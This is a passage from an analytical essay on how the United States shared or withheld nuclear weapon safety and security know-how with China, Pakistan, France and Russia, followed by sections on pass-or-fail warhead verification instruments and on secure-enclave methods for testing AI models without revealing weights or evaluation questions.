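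The State Department limited the exchange to non-proliferation and nuclear safeguards, the methods for keeping track of uranium and plutonium. A group of officials from six parts of the government supervised the laboratories' contacts. Hecker writes that most of Washington worried about Chinese espionage and about possible Chinese links with the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. Such links add to the risk of sharing, because a recipient may pass information to a third country as well as use it itself.

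*Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) dates the formal programme from 1995. The programme's first substantial joint project demonstrated ways to protect and account for nuclear material at a civilian site. The equipment was displayed in Beijing for a week in June 1998. A country can use such equipment without revealing how its warheads work, so it was much easier to share than a modern lock.

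Hecker's account supports Ding on one point, because the American scientists also thought that the most sensitive help would require a long working relationship. They hoped that work in open fields would build enough trust to discuss weapons safety later. But Hecker says that they lost the close ties they had already built with Chinese weapons scientists because of supervision from Washington. On this reading, the scientists were starting to trust each other, although their governments were not. Ding's theory gives most weight to the relationship between technical experts, and here political distrust seems to have kept that relationship from developing.

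Hecker does not mention the fear that China would learn to defeat American locks. He advocated cooperation and may say less about objections he disagreed with, but the reasons he does report would have applied even to a simple device. His account therefore leaves some doubt about how much the lock's complexity affected the decision. A comparison with the Soviet case can't settle this, because in the 1990s talks with China, the Americans had a more complicated lock to protect and also faced a different political situation.

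### The Cox report

The exchange ended after a U.S. House committee led by Christopher Cox investigated Chinese spying. In 1995 an informant had walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that China held detailed information about the W88, a modern American submarine warhead. The committee's 1999 report charged that China had spied on the relatively open American laboratories for decades and was almost certainly still doing so, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The China Problem*. Brandt and Hecker write that the committee also accused China of using the laboratory exchange itself to gather intelligence.

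The Chinese government answered with a demonstration for news cameras. A professional web surfer in Beijing opened an American website and downloaded technical details of advanced American warheads (Laris, 1999, *Chinese Surfer Downloads U.S. Nuclear Data*). This showed that a good deal of information was already public, but it couldn't rule out that China had stolen other information.

A panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah examined the damage for the head of American intelligence. According to Hecker, it concluded that China had obtained classified weapons information by espionage and had probably used it to guide its own designs rather than to copy American ones. The panel nevertheless advised the government to assess the laboratory contacts separately, because they might be valuable for safety. Scholars at Stanford University found that the Cox report had some important facts wrong and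 drew unwarranted conclusions. Hecker, who is not a neutral judge because he directed Los Alamos for most of the period in question, adds that nobody has proved the allegations of Chinese espionage there.

China then broke off contact between its weapons scientists and the American laboratories. A Chinese general later said contact could resume only if the Americans wrote a letter stating that past cooperation had been legal and had benefited both sides. American officials could agree that it had been legal but would not write that it had been beneficial, and the exchange between the weapons laboratories never resumed.

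### What withholding achieved

China worked on the safety of its weapons without American help. It says that it demonstrated insensitive high explosives in its last nuclear test, in July 1996. Hecker's 1994 paper suggested that Russia might already have given China some help with locks, but this was a guess. His later review of Russian sources found that cooperation between the two countries' weapons complexes began in 1992 and was mainly about weapons science, not safety.

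The tests also give some support to the officials who were reluctant to help. In 1994 Chinese scientists told Hecker they needed a few more tests to make their weapons safer. One took place on 7 October, during the week he spent at their main laboratory, although he did not know about it at the time. According to a 2025 history by Hui Zhang, which Hecker cites, the test demonstrated principles for a more advanced warhead that later made missiles with several warheads possible. The whole test series helped China make its warheads smaller and lighter as well as safer. An American advising on safer warhead design would have worked close to the part of the programme that made Chinese missiles more powerful. A lock has less to do with a warhead's size and weight, so this objection is weaker for PALs than for insensitive explosives.

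A later exchange avoided part of the problem. Between 2014 and 2020, Stanford University brought American and Chinese experts together to discuss nuclear terrorism and other dangers. Brandt and Hecker explain that the organizers focused on defining threats and working out what a security system had to do. They reasoned that China could by then build whatever equipment it thought necessary, so a good description of the problem would help it more than an American design. This approach also largely avoided concerns about giving away intellectual property.

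### Pakistan: fences but not locks

Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. After the attacks of September 2001, American officials feared that terrorists, or insiders sympathetic to them, might get hold of a Pakistani weapon. The United States spent roughly $100 million helping Pakistan guard its arsenal, according to a 2007 press report quoted by Arms Control Wonk. The help included fences, sensors and equipment for detecting nuclear material.

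This equipment goes around a weapon rather than inside it, so an engineer planning a fence needs to know the length of the perimeter and the likely direction of an intruder, but not how the warhead is armed. The locations are also sensitive, and Pakistan did not want to reveal those either. It could accept equipment and training in the United States and then install the equipment itself.

The United States refused to share PALs and environmental sensing devices (ESDs), which keep a weapon from arming until it senses a normal flight, after officials who feared revealing too much about American weapons won the argument. In the same press report, Agnew, by then in his eighties, again disagreed, arguing that any country that acquired nuclear weapons should get help with its locks.

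Besides the refusal, the Americans' questions were an obstacle. According to Ding, Pakistan wanted the concept of the devices, while the Americans asked for details of Pakistan's weapon designs. Engineers need such details to fit the devices to a particular warhead and missile. But an intelligence service would have asked for the same details, and Pakistan had no way to tell why the Americans wanted them.

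The United States could hardly have disproved Pakistan's suspicion that the locks contained a hidden "kill switch." Letting Pakistan take a device apart would have revealed the design the United States wanted to protect, while keeping it sealed would have left the suspicion in place. Sharing only the concept would avoid the risk of a hidden switch, because Pakistani engineers would build the hardware themselves. This may be why Pakistan asked for nothing more.

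Sharing only the concept in McNaughton's speech would have risked very little for the United States, but it would also have achieved little, because Pakistan could already read the speech. Pakistan was more likely to need an explanation more detailed than the speech but short of a finished Category F lock, such as which mistakes the Americans had made with their early designs. Pakistani officials later said that their own engineers had developed coded locks. Outsiders can't check how well these work, so nobody can say how much safer Pakistan's weapons would have been with American advice.

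### Would Pakistan keep safer weapons closer to use?

Some opponents of sharing also objected that safety technology might encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons ready for use, a concern that would apply even if the explanation revealed nothing. Outside experts generally believed that Pakistan stored its weapons in pieces, with the nuclear core apart from the rest. A thief would then have to steal several parts and put them together, and an accident with any one of them could not cause a nuclear explosion. If Pakistan had good locks and sensing devices, its leaders might feel able to keep complete weapons on missiles at all times. The devices would make each weapon safer at any given moment, but the weapons would be ready for use much more of the time.

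Whether this would make matters worse depends on how much the locks reduce the daily risk and how far their owner changes its behaviour. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Pakistan would keep its weapons assembled for 20 days in a typical year without locks, and for all 365 with locks. The weapons would then be exposed to danger for about 18 times as long. If the locks made each day ten times safer, the yearly risk would still almost double. If they made each day a hundred times safer, the yearly risk would fall by about four-fifths.

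Economists call this change in behaviour risk compensation. The best-known study is Sam Peltzman's *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), which examined the safety equipment that the American government required in cars from the mid-1960s. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20 per cent higher without it. Peltzman used data from 1947 to 1965 to estimate how the death rate depended on factors such as income, speed and alcohol, then calculated what it would have been in later years without the new rules. The actual death rate was no lower than his estimate. He concluded that drivers had responded to safer cars by driving less carefully. His figures over time suggested that the rules had saved some people inside cars but led to more pedestrian deaths and more non-fatal accidents.

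Later studies mostly found a smaller effect. Robert Crandall and John Graham, in *Automobile Safety Regulation and Offsetting Behavior* (1984), concluded that the rules had saved lives overall, even allowing for some careless driving. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), by Alma Cohen and Liran Einav, found that belt use in the United States reduced deaths, though by less than the government had estimated, and found no significant evidence that belts made people drive carelessly. But Russell Sobel and Todd Nesbit reported in 2007 that professional stock-car racers did drive more recklessly as their cars became safer.

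Racing drivers may be the better comparison for a nuclear state, because they gain directly from taking more risk. Likewise, a government that can keep its weapons ready without fearing theft gains protection against a surprise attack. The American experience suggests the same, since the number of American nuclear weapons in Europe kept growing during the 1960s, to roughly 7,000, after the United States started fitting locks. The locks answered one of the main objections to keeping weapons there, but the Cold War might have produced the same growth without them.

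Those who favoured sharing replied that Pakistan would assemble its weapons in a crisis anyway. It fought India at Kargil in 1999, and the two armies faced each other along the border again in 2001 and 2002. Soldiers may then move complete weapons by road, at short notice and under great strain. Storing the weapons in pieces would no longer protect them, and those without locks would be at their most vulnerable.

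This is a good answer for the crisis days, but not for what Pakistan would do the rest of the year. India's forces probably influence that more than any lock does. Pakistan had received no American locks when, in 2011, it tested the Nasr, a short-range nuclear missile intended to stop an Indian invasion. If Pakistan's own locks made its commanders more willing to deploy such a missile, refusing American help did not prevent risk compensation. It may only have left Pakistan with worse locks.

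Higher readiness carries another risk that locks do little to reduce. Leaders who wrongly believe an attack is under way can issue the correct codes and fire ready weapons within minutes. Storing weapons in pieces leaves more time to discover the mistake. The objection is therefore strongest where a lock would persuade a country to stop storing its weapons in pieces, and weak where the weapons are already on missiles, as many Soviet ones were.

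### What the law forbade

American officials also said that the law prevented them from helping. They cited the US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which didn't yet exist when McNaughton gave his speech and entered into force in 1970.

Under Article I of the treaty, a nuclear-weapon state may not transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone. It also may not "in any way" assist, encourage or induce a non-nuclear-weapon state to make or acquire them. The treaty counts a country as a nuclear-weapon state if it exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967.

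China exploded its first nuclear weapon in October 1964, so the treaty's ban on assistance did not cover it, even though China joined only in 1992. The ban on transfers did cover China, but explaining to China how to lock its own weapons would not have given it a weapon or control over one. The reason the Department of Energy gave Agnew in the early 1980s therefore looks weak. The officials may have read "control" broadly or used the treaty to avoid an argument about policy.

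The treaty was a more serious obstacle in Pakistan's case. Pakistan first tested a nuclear weapon in 1998, so under the treaty it is still a non-nuclear-weapon state. A lock does not help anyone cause a nuclear explosion, and adding one to a finished weapon is arguably not assistance with making or acquiring the weapon. But advice on building a lock into a new warhead comes close to advice on the warhead. The treaty has no court to decide such questions, so the American government had to choose between a strict and a lenient reading. Other governments might also have seen American help as acceptance of Pakistan's arsenal, and so as encouragement to the next country that wanted one.

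The Atomic Energy Act was stricter. It restricts information about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons from the moment somebody produces it, even if no official has marked it secret. The government may share such information with another country under a formal agreement, but the provisions for sharing weapon designs apply only to countries that have a mutual defence arrangement with the United States, so a rival could not qualify. An engineer who explained the inside of a Category F lock to a Chinese or Pakistani colleague without authority would have risked prosecution.

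The Act also lets the government declassify information that it can publish without undue risk to national defence. Officials could therefore describe the purpose and principle of a lock in public in 1962, and later governments could do the same. They could also supply fences and sensors, which contain no weapon information. The law was a barrier to the long technical conversations that a modern lock requires, but the government could have published a fuller general explanation if it had judged the risk acceptable.

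## Historical cases: how France and Russia were helped without weapon designs

American engineers helped France in the 1970s and Russia from 1994 by sharing more than a public speech about a lock but less than a set of weapon drawings. France was an ally and Russia had only recently stopped being an enemy, so neither case is quite the same as helping a rival. In both cases, though, the Americans wanted to keep their own weapon designs secret, and rivals could use some of the same methods.

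### France: principles but not details

For most of the 1960s the United States refused to help the French nuclear programme. President Nixon secretly reversed this policy after meeting President Pompidou in February 1970, according to the Wilson Center's *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program, 1969-1975*, a commentary on declassified American documents. Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, thought a better French nuclear force would strengthen the West against the Soviet Union. French records remain closed, so historians rely almost entirely on American sources.

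In March 1971 Nixon approved giving France technical advice on its missiles, but only where the advice would not "provide France with a distinct new capability", according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *National Security Decision Memorandum 103, 'Military Cooperation with France'* (1971). He also approved talks on the safety of nuclear weapons, which caused much less argument inside his government.

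In November 1971, Secretary of State William Rogers sent the rules for the safety talks to the American embassy in Paris (Rogers, 1971, *Cable from William P. Rogers to American Embassy Paris*). His cable passed on a letter from John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, that set out which procedures and systems the two sides could discuss. The letter excluded two legal categories of secret. Restricted Data covers the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons. Formerly Restricted Data covers their military use, including how the armed forces store them and keep them safe, so excluding it ruled out much of the subject of the talks.

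According to Ding, the instructions let the Americans discuss types of component but not weapon design. Under such a rule, an engineer could say that a weapon contains an acceleration sensor, but not where the sensor sits or what it is wired to. In the Wilson Center's example, the Americans could explain the principles of the coded lock (PAL) but not its details. On paper, then, France would learn little more about American locks than the Soviet Union could have learned from McNaughton's speech nine years earlier. France may have learned more in practice, because a document from December 1971 contains a loophole that would have allowed the Americans to share some of the details.

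Congress had to agree before the talks could start. At a hearing, its atomic energy committee discussed who had proposed the talks, how they would affect relations with Moscow, and what the engineers could share. Most members were in favour of the talks (Eliot, 1971, *Memorandum from Theodore L Eliot Jr. to Henry A. Kissinger*).

The talks began in June 1972. American officials had welcomed them partly as a way to learn more about the French arsenal. Pakistan later suspected the same motive when Americans asked about its weapons. The French and American governments had promised not to tell third parties about the talks, but the Americans kept the British informed. A recipient therefore has to consider both what the sharer will learn and whom the sharer will tell.

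### What an exchange looked like

French and American missile engineers agreed on ground rules in June 1971. The French would send summaries of their technical problems, the Americans would reply with advice, and further talks would follow. The problems ranged from propulsion to electrical connectors. The French also took the American team to Bordeaux to see the missiles and the plant that produced them.

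The French described each problem first, so the Americans had time to decide what they could say about it and could answer without describing their own missiles. To get this advice, the French had to reveal details of their own programme. In 1975, Lodal and Sonnenfeldt told Kissinger in *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff* that the next missile meeting would consist mainly of the French describing their new M-4 missile and the results of recent tests.

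The limit on new capabilities proved hard to keep. By mid-1972 the French were asking about smaller warheads and the next generation of missiles, and in May 1973 Foster was discussing with his French counterpart how to distinguish existing missiles from new ones. Two years later President Ford allowed help protecting missiles from nuclear effects, and some information on missiles that carry several warheads.

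The Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Memorandum 299* records that Ford extended the safety talks to underground testing, to make French tests safer and to encourage France to stop testing in the atmosphere. The help included information on instruments. Instruments that record an underground explosion can also help weapon designers learn from it, so this safety assistance may also have improved French weapons.

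### How much a yes or no gives away

The public learned of all this in 1989, when Richard Ullman, a political scientist at Princeton, published an article based on interviews with more than 100 former officials. His most sensational claim, according to *The French Bomb, with Secret U.S. Help* (Burr, 2011), was that the Americans had used "negative guidance" to help France perfect its warheads. Negative guidance means telling a recipient whether its own approach is on the right track without supplying the answer, which Burr compares to the game of twenty questions.

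In the declassified documents, the term refers to help with warheads, not to the safety talks. In August 1973 the French defence minister, Robert Galley, went secretly to California to get Kissinger's advice on the trigger of a French warhead, the part that sets off the main explosion. According to *Memorandum of Conversation* (1973), the American record of the meeting, Kissinger proposed that the Americans could "critique what you are doing" and say when the French were going the wrong way. He believed this did not need the consent of Congress, apparently because the Americans would not share any of their own designs.

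But his own aide, Helmut Sonnenfeldt, told French officials in 1975 that the Atomic Energy Act was an obstacle to even this indirect help. Burr could not establish from the documents when negative guidance became available. Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, then the French president, later mentioned the technique in his memoirs, according to WMD Junction's *US-French Nuclear Cooperation*. When Ullman's article appeared, the American government insisted that its cooperation with France had always complied with the Act (Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Shared A-Secrets With France*). France confirmed that it had received technical help but said that its nuclear forces did not depend on foreign technology (Los Angeles Times' *The World*, 1989).

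Sonnenfeldt had reason to be careful, because many short answers can together reveal a lot. A series of n yes-or-no answers can distinguish up to 2ⁿ possibilities, so twenty answers could in principle pick out one design from 1,048,576.

A questioner reaches that limit only if each question splits the remaining possibilities in half. Suppose a laboratory has sixteen candidate designs and only one will work. Four questions, each about a feature that half the remaining designs share, would identify it. If the laboratory can only ask whether each design in turn is the right one, it may need fifteen questions.

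An answer also conveys less information when the questioner already expects it. Information theorists measure the average information in a yes-or-no answer, in bits, as −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), where p is the chance of a yes. The maximum is one bit, when p is one half. If the Americans approved only one French proposal in ten, an answer would convey 0.47 bits on average, but a yes would convey 3.3 bits. A sharer that mostly says no should therefore think hardest about when it would say yes.

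The number of bits shared does not measure the harm, however. Galley described his request as "choosing between two ways of triggering", which is one bit at most. If each way took three years to develop and test, that bit could save France three years. French engineers could have found the answer themselves, but American help would have saved them time and money, which is what they said they wanted.

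People also rarely answer only yes or no. A refusal is in effect a third answer, and twenty questions with three possible answers each can distinguish about 3.5 billion possibilities. The sharer can keep refusals from giving away the answer by deciding beforehand which subjects are closed and refusing every question about them, whatever the true answer. Giving reasons is harder to avoid. An engineer who says that a design will fail will probably be asked why, and the explanation may reveal far more than one bit.

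Each answer also reveals something about the sharer. If an American tells a French colleague that a certain trigger is a dead end, the colleague can guess that the Americans have tried it and that their warheads probably do not contain it.

The method seems to suit safety devices better than triggers. A recipient could describe its own sensing device and ask whether the Americans knew of any way it might arm the weapon by mistake. A warning might prevent an accident without revealing how the Americans had solved the problem. But the warning would be dangerous if American weapons still had the same fault, because the recipient would learn where to look for it.

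### Russia: helping to build a Russian system

American engineers worked directly with the Russians they were helping. In December 1994 the two governments agreed to exchange technical information about the safety and security of nuclear warheads, under an agreement known as the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange. Ding follows the cooperation until 2007. It was overseen by a joint steering committee, where the two governments could settle the limits of a project before engineers discussed the details.

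One project, called TOBOS, produced a system for monitoring warhead containers. Such a system typically has sensors that detect when somebody opens or moves a container, and it alerts the guards. The principle is easy to explain, but the system has to fit the container, keep working through a long journey and communicate with the guards' equipment. If it gives too many false alarms, the guards will stop paying attention. It is therefore a fairly integrated measure, and a description alone would not have been much use.

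The Americans helped Russian engineers build their own system instead of supplying a finished one. They also joined in the tests and helped find faults. Both sides kept software code, performance data and the system's limits out of the talks.

An invented example shows why the limits are sensitive. Suppose that a monitor checks each container once a minute. A thief who knows the interval also knows how long he has after each check, but an engineer can design a similar monitor knowing only that the checks are regular. The Americans could therefore give useful advice without learning the interval, and the Russians could choose it after the visit. This rule must have been harder to follow during fault-finding, because anyone who helps to trace a fault learns at least one way the system can fail.

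Because Russian engineers had built the system themselves, they also had little reason to fear a hidden "kill switch", as Pakistani officials did.

It helped that these scientists had worked together before. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site, first in Nevada and then at Semipalatinsk in Soviet Kazakhstan. The two governments wanted to know whether they could verify a treaty that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. The Americans lowered a cable into a hole near the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushed the cable, and the rate at which the cable shortened indicated how powerful the explosion was.

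This work required the visitors to spend weeks at the other side's most secret sites, but not to see inside the bomb. They worked on a practical problem with people who had spent their careers preparing to fight them. In February 1992, soon after the Soviet Union broke up, the directors of the American and Russian weapons laboratories visited one another's laboratories. When the governments signed the 1994 agreement, some of the scientists had known each other for six years.

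Simpler equipment didn't require such a history. The Nunn-Lugar programme, named after the two senators who sponsored it in 1991, supplied Russia with armoured blankets to protect warheads from gunfire and upgrades for the railway wagons that carried the warheads. To make a blanket, the manufacturer needs to know roughly how large the load is and what kind of bullet might hit it. This equipment stayed outside the weapon, as did the fences that the United States later gave Pakistan.

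### How much four cases can prove

Ding uses archives and 20 interviews to compare the Russian case with the Soviet, Chinese and Pakistani ones, but does not include France in the comparison. He argues that the United States could describe a simple lock even to an enemy, but could share complex measures only with Russia, where engineers had built up trust.

The Soviet case is his best evidence against a purely political explanation. The Americans described the lock between 1961 and 1963, when the Berlin Wall was built and the Cuban missile crisis took place, so friendly relations can't be the reason. But the help was little more than a public description, which was also available to China and Pakistan. In that sense, the United States shared the simple lock with everybody, whereas sharing in the Russian case took years of joint engineering.

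Both the lock and the politics had changed since the 1960s, which casts doubt on the whole comparison as well as on the Chinese case. The United States never offered a complex device to an enemy in the 1960s or refused to explain a simple one in the 1990s, so the historical cases can't separate the effects of the two changes.

With only four cases, several explanations can fit. If each case can turn out in two ways, an explanation that matches each one only by chance has a one in sixteen chance of matching all four. Someone who tried twelve such explanations would have a better than even chance of finding one that fitted. Ding's explanation is more credible than these, because Collins's study of laser builders gives independent reason to believe that complicated technology spreads through personal contact. Still, the match between theory and cases is weaker evidence than it first appears.

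The most serious rival explanation is the Soviet collapse. In 1994 Russia was short of money and guarding a huge arsenal in a country where much else had broken down. The United States worried more about stolen Russian warheads than about strong Russian forces. Both governments therefore had pressing reasons to agree on assistance, however complex the technology was.

Chinese scientists asked Hecker that year for cooperation on weapon safety, but the State Department did not allow it. Two months after the request, the United States signed an agreement on the same subject with Russia. The same administration was in office, and the same American laboratories were ready to do the work. American and Russian scientists had a closer working relationship, as Ding's theory requires, but their governments also got on better, so the comparison does not show which of the two explains the different outcomes.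 The 1988 Joint Verification Experiment shows that the scientists' relationship began before the Soviet collapse, but Mikhail Gorbachev had already improved relations with Washington by then.

The French case also supports the political explanation. Kissinger rationed technical help to gain influence over French diplomacy, and said he wanted to make Galley "drool". After the two governments fell out over the Middle East war of October 1973, the new subjects Galley had raised made no progress, although the technology had not become any more complex. Laird, in *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Laird to President Nixon*, likewise argued that a solid relationship required concrete steps by France, such as progress on American claims for the cost of moving forces out of the country in 1966. This is consistent with Ding, who accepts that political will matters, but it means that officials can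 stop a transfer that engineers are capable of making.

Ding's argument is stronger when he compares different measures offered to the same country. Pakistan got fences and sensors but no locks, and China got help with tracking nuclear material but not with warheads. Hostility between governments can't easily explain these differences, because each comparison involves one recipient in broadly the same political climate. The comparisons therefore show that the kind of measure mattered.

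The measures that the United States shared were simpler, but they were also further from the warhead, so these cases do not show that complexity was what mattered. Officials may have withheld anything close to the weapon, however simple it was. TOBOS is consistent with both explanations. It was complex and the two countries built it together, which suggests that trust can overcome complexity. But it monitored a container, so it does not show that even trusted engineers could have shared a device from deep inside a warhead.

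In all four cases, the United States was also the country sharing the technology, under the same secrecy law and through much the same institutions. A state that kept fewer secrets by law, or had less confidence in its lead, might behave differently.

Ding's interviews also deserve some caution. Ullman spoke to five times as many people, yet they dated the start of the French programme to 1973, although Nixon had made the basic decision in 1970. They also thought the French programme was highly sophisticated, whereas Foster had privately told Kissinger that it was the worst in the world. Ding could check memories against archives, but governments have probably not yet released many of the papers from the 1990s and 2000s.

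### Conversations that nobody can check

Documents also have gaps. Ullman's interviewees admitted that nobody could be confident of what American engineers had told their French colleagues over lunch and dinner once they had permission to talk. Any negative guidance given at these meals may have gone unrecorded. A rule that lets engineers discuss types of component but not designs has to work in these conversations, where they must apply it from memory when a friend asks an interesting question.

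Ding recognizes that this complicates his own argument, because the personal networks that carry safety knowledge between countries can also carry secrets. Trust makes engineers more willing to explain why a device failed, which the recipient needs to know. But it also makes them less guarded about everything else, and a government can't easily prevent that without making them less willing to discuss failures.

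Officials can limit what they reveal by asking for questions in advance, as the Americans did with the French, or by having the recipient do the building, as in Russia. They can also have someone sit in on the discussions, though Hecker blamed close supervision from Washington for American scientists losing their ties with Chinese colleagues.

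## Experiments: confirming a fact about a secret object without revealing it

The engineers who advised France and Russia had to judge how much each answer gave away. Arms control researchers have tried to build that judgement into equipment. When a country promises to dismantle nuclear warheads, an inspector wants to know that the object in a sealed container is a real warhead, but the country that owns it (the host) can't let anyone learn its design. The researchers were working on disarmament, not safety, but an AI developer has much the same problem if it wants to convince a rival that its model is safe without handing over the model.

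### An instrument that shows only pass or fail

The older solution is an information barrier. Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) describe it as a set of technical measures and procedures that lets an inspector make an unclassified measurement of a classified object. An instrument takes the secret reading, compares it with an agreed standard and displays only whether the object passed.

Britain and Norway have been developing one together since 2007, according to their working paper *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), written for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Their instrument measures gamma rays from plutonium, which indicate the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240. A host may regard the exact ratio in its warheads as secret, so the instrument shows only whether the ratio is above an agreed threshold. The threshold has to stay fixed, because an inspector who could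 keep resetting it could work out the ratio from repeated answers, as with negative guidance.

Both the host and the inspector have to trust the instrument. The host fears that it will store or transmit the secret reading, and the inspector fears that the host has altered it to show a pass no matter what it measures. The inspector would like to take it apart after the measurement, but the host has good reason to keep it because it may have stored secret information.

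Britain and Norway tried to solve this by jointly designing the instrument from ordinary commercial components. They also wrote its software twice, once in a high-level language and once in code much closer to the machine's instructions, to see which version was easier to check. In 2012 they tested the instrument at Dounreay in Scotland on plutonium samples of several hundred grams, and then improved its accuracy. It can now confirm weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory. The two governments still call it a research tool because they have not settled how to interpret a result when nobody knows what is in the container.

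An exercise in December 2010 had already shown that even when a pass-or-fail reading reveals almost nothing, a host may have to disclose a good deal about its buildings and routines before an inspector will believe it. Norwegians played the inspectors at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment. For security reasons, the hosts did not give them plans of the building or discuss how the warhead containers were made. The inspectors therefore couldn't judge whether their seals and detector would work on the containers, or whether the host could fake the measurement, and they left without fully understanding the site. Norway and the United Kingdom concluded that the two sides would have to exchange a lot of information for inspections to work.

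### Comparing warheads without recording their secrets

In 2014 Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a method that leaves no secret information in the instrument. It adapts the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic technique for convincing someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else. The host claims that several objects are identical to a reference warhead. The inspector might choose the reference from a missile in active service, since a host is unlikely to arm its missiles with fakes.

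*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) describes a test in which a beam of neutrons passes through an object to a row of detectors behind it. Dense parts of the object stop more neutrons, so the detector counts would form a picture, like an X-ray, that reveals the design. To prevent this, the host privately exposes the detectors to neutrons beforehand, giving each one a starting count, or preload. Each preload equals an agreed total minus the count that the object should add.

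Suppose there are three detectors and the agreed total is 1,000, the number each would count with nothing in the way. Suppose also that the fake differs from the reference only in the middle.

| Detector | Neutrons through the reference | Preload | Total behind a genuine item | Neutrons through the fake | Total behind the fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 |
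| Middle | 800 | 200 | 1,000 | 600 | 800 |
| Right | 300 | 700 | 1,000 | 300 | 1,000 |

Every detector behind a genuine item reads 1,000, as if the beam had passed through empty air. If the item is the fake, the middle detector reads 200 too low, which exposes the fraud but also reveals how the fake differs from the reference at that point. A host that cheats therefore risks revealing its secrets, and an honest host can leak information in the same way if it prepares its preloads carelessly.

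Neutrons arrive at random, so real totals would scatter around 1,000. These counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose typical scatter is the square root of the average, here about 32. The preload also consists of real neutron counts, so it adds its own scatter, which brings the total scatter to about 32 at every detector. If the host could load exactly 500, 200 and 700 instead, the totals would still average 1,000 but would scatter by about 22 on the left, 28 in the middle and 17 on the right. With enough repetitions, an inspector could reconstruct the secret picture from the scatter alone.

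A host might also prepare a preload that matches its fake. To guard against this, the inspector randomly assigns the sets of preloaded detectors to the objects, including the reference. Suppose a host presents one genuine reference and nine fakes, with one genuine preload and nine fake ones. Everything matches only if the genuine preload is assigned to the reference, which has a one in ten chance. If a mismatch goes undetected one time in ten, the cheating succeeds 19 per cent of the time (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1). A second independent round would reduce that to under 4 per cent.

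### The test with metal cubes

Philippe and colleagues tried the comparison at a Princeton laboratory, using two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel under a metal hood in place of a warhead. Their seven detectors were glass tubes of gel containing droplets of superheated liquid. A neutron that strikes a droplet can turn it into a visible bubble, which remains until someone compresses the gel. The detectors have no electronics that the host could tamper with or the inspector could use to read the preload.

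The team added up ten measurements of each arrangement, for an agreed total of about 1,200 bubbles per detector. They calculated the probability that a genuine item would, by chance, give a result at least as uneven as the one they saw. This probability was 47 per cent for an arrangement identical to the reference, so nothing looked wrong. It was less than one in a thousand trillion when they swapped the pattern from left to right, added a steel cube or removed one.

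The hardest change to detect was an aluminium cube in place of a steel one. A genuine item would give a result like the fake's 1.3 per cent of the time, so the fake would have passed if the two sides had set the threshold for rejection at 1 per cent. A 5 per cent threshold would have caught it, but would also reject one genuine item in twenty. Philippe and colleagues suggest repeated testing for differences this small.

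The team tested simple objects from one direction, with neutrons of one energy and no nuclear material. The full method relies on an inspector who can choose among many angles and energies, because two different objects may look alike from one side. The scatter also still contained some information, because it depended partly on the reference object. The team had measured that object only ten times before making the preloads, and a host could reduce this dependence by measuring for longer.

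Even a perfect comparison shows only that an object matches the reference. If the reference is fake, every object that matches it is fake too. Delegates at a British and Norwegian workshop in 2011 called this the initialization problem. It also affects attempts to monitor AI computing.

### Testing an AI model with secret questions

In warhead inspections, the secrets belong mainly to the host, but when an outside organization tests an AI model, both sides have secrets. The developer protects the model's weights, and the tester protects its questions. A developer that has seen the questions may train its next model on them, even by accident, and that model's score then means little. Questions about biological weapons may also be dangerous themselves. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out that many proposals for outside testing protected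 only the developer.

Researchers have tried to protect both sides with a secure enclave, hardware that encrypts its memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The hardware also produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running. Each side checks that the fingerprint matches software it has already approved before sending in its secrets. The software then runs the test and releases the agreed result.

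*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes an early trial in which the UK AI Safety Institute tested a model supplied by the developer Anthropic. Anthropic supplied the old language model GPT-2 and the institute supplied a published set of biology questions, both as public stand-ins. The test took under two hours once everything was loaded. Anthropic could read the institute's testing code but not its questions.

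Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues measured the cost and speed of such a test in *Attestable Audits* (2025). They ran Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model, in an enclave on ordinary processors because their enclave did not support graphics chips (GPUs), which run AI models much faster. Processing 100,000 tokens (word fragments) cost $5.80, compared with $0.12 on a GPU without an enclave, and took about a hundred times as long. They also had to compress the model to fit in memory, and it scored 51 per cent on a test of general knowledge, compared with 59 per cent for the uncompressed version. The compressed model scored about the same without the enclave, so most of the loss came from compression and other differences in set-up. A tester who relied on such a result would need some assurance that the compressed model was as safe as the one the public uses.

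By 2026 enclaves could include a GPU. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a commercial Google model, with questions that no model had processed before, on subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. AVERI, a non-profit that audits AI systems, encrypted the questions and judged the answers. The researchers, many of whom work for Google, found that legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing. They cite NVIDIA, which makes the GPU, for the claim that the enclave slows computing by less than 5 per cent.

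Each side also has to know that the other's code won't leak its secrets. The plan was to let a developer redact sensitive lines if software could verify that the hidden parts used only approved operations, none of which can send data out. Google's code relied on too many proprietary components for this, so nobody could check all of it, but AVERI accepted the arrangement.

An enclave protects its users unless the cloud company and the chipmaker work together against them. Like the plutonium instrument, it convinces only those who trust the people who made it. In this test Google owned both the model and the cloud, and its services also verified the fingerprint. AVERI might reasonably trust Google in all these roles, but a rival government probably would not. A Chinese laboratory might also doubt an American chipmaker.

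### Proving a score, and proving how a model was trained

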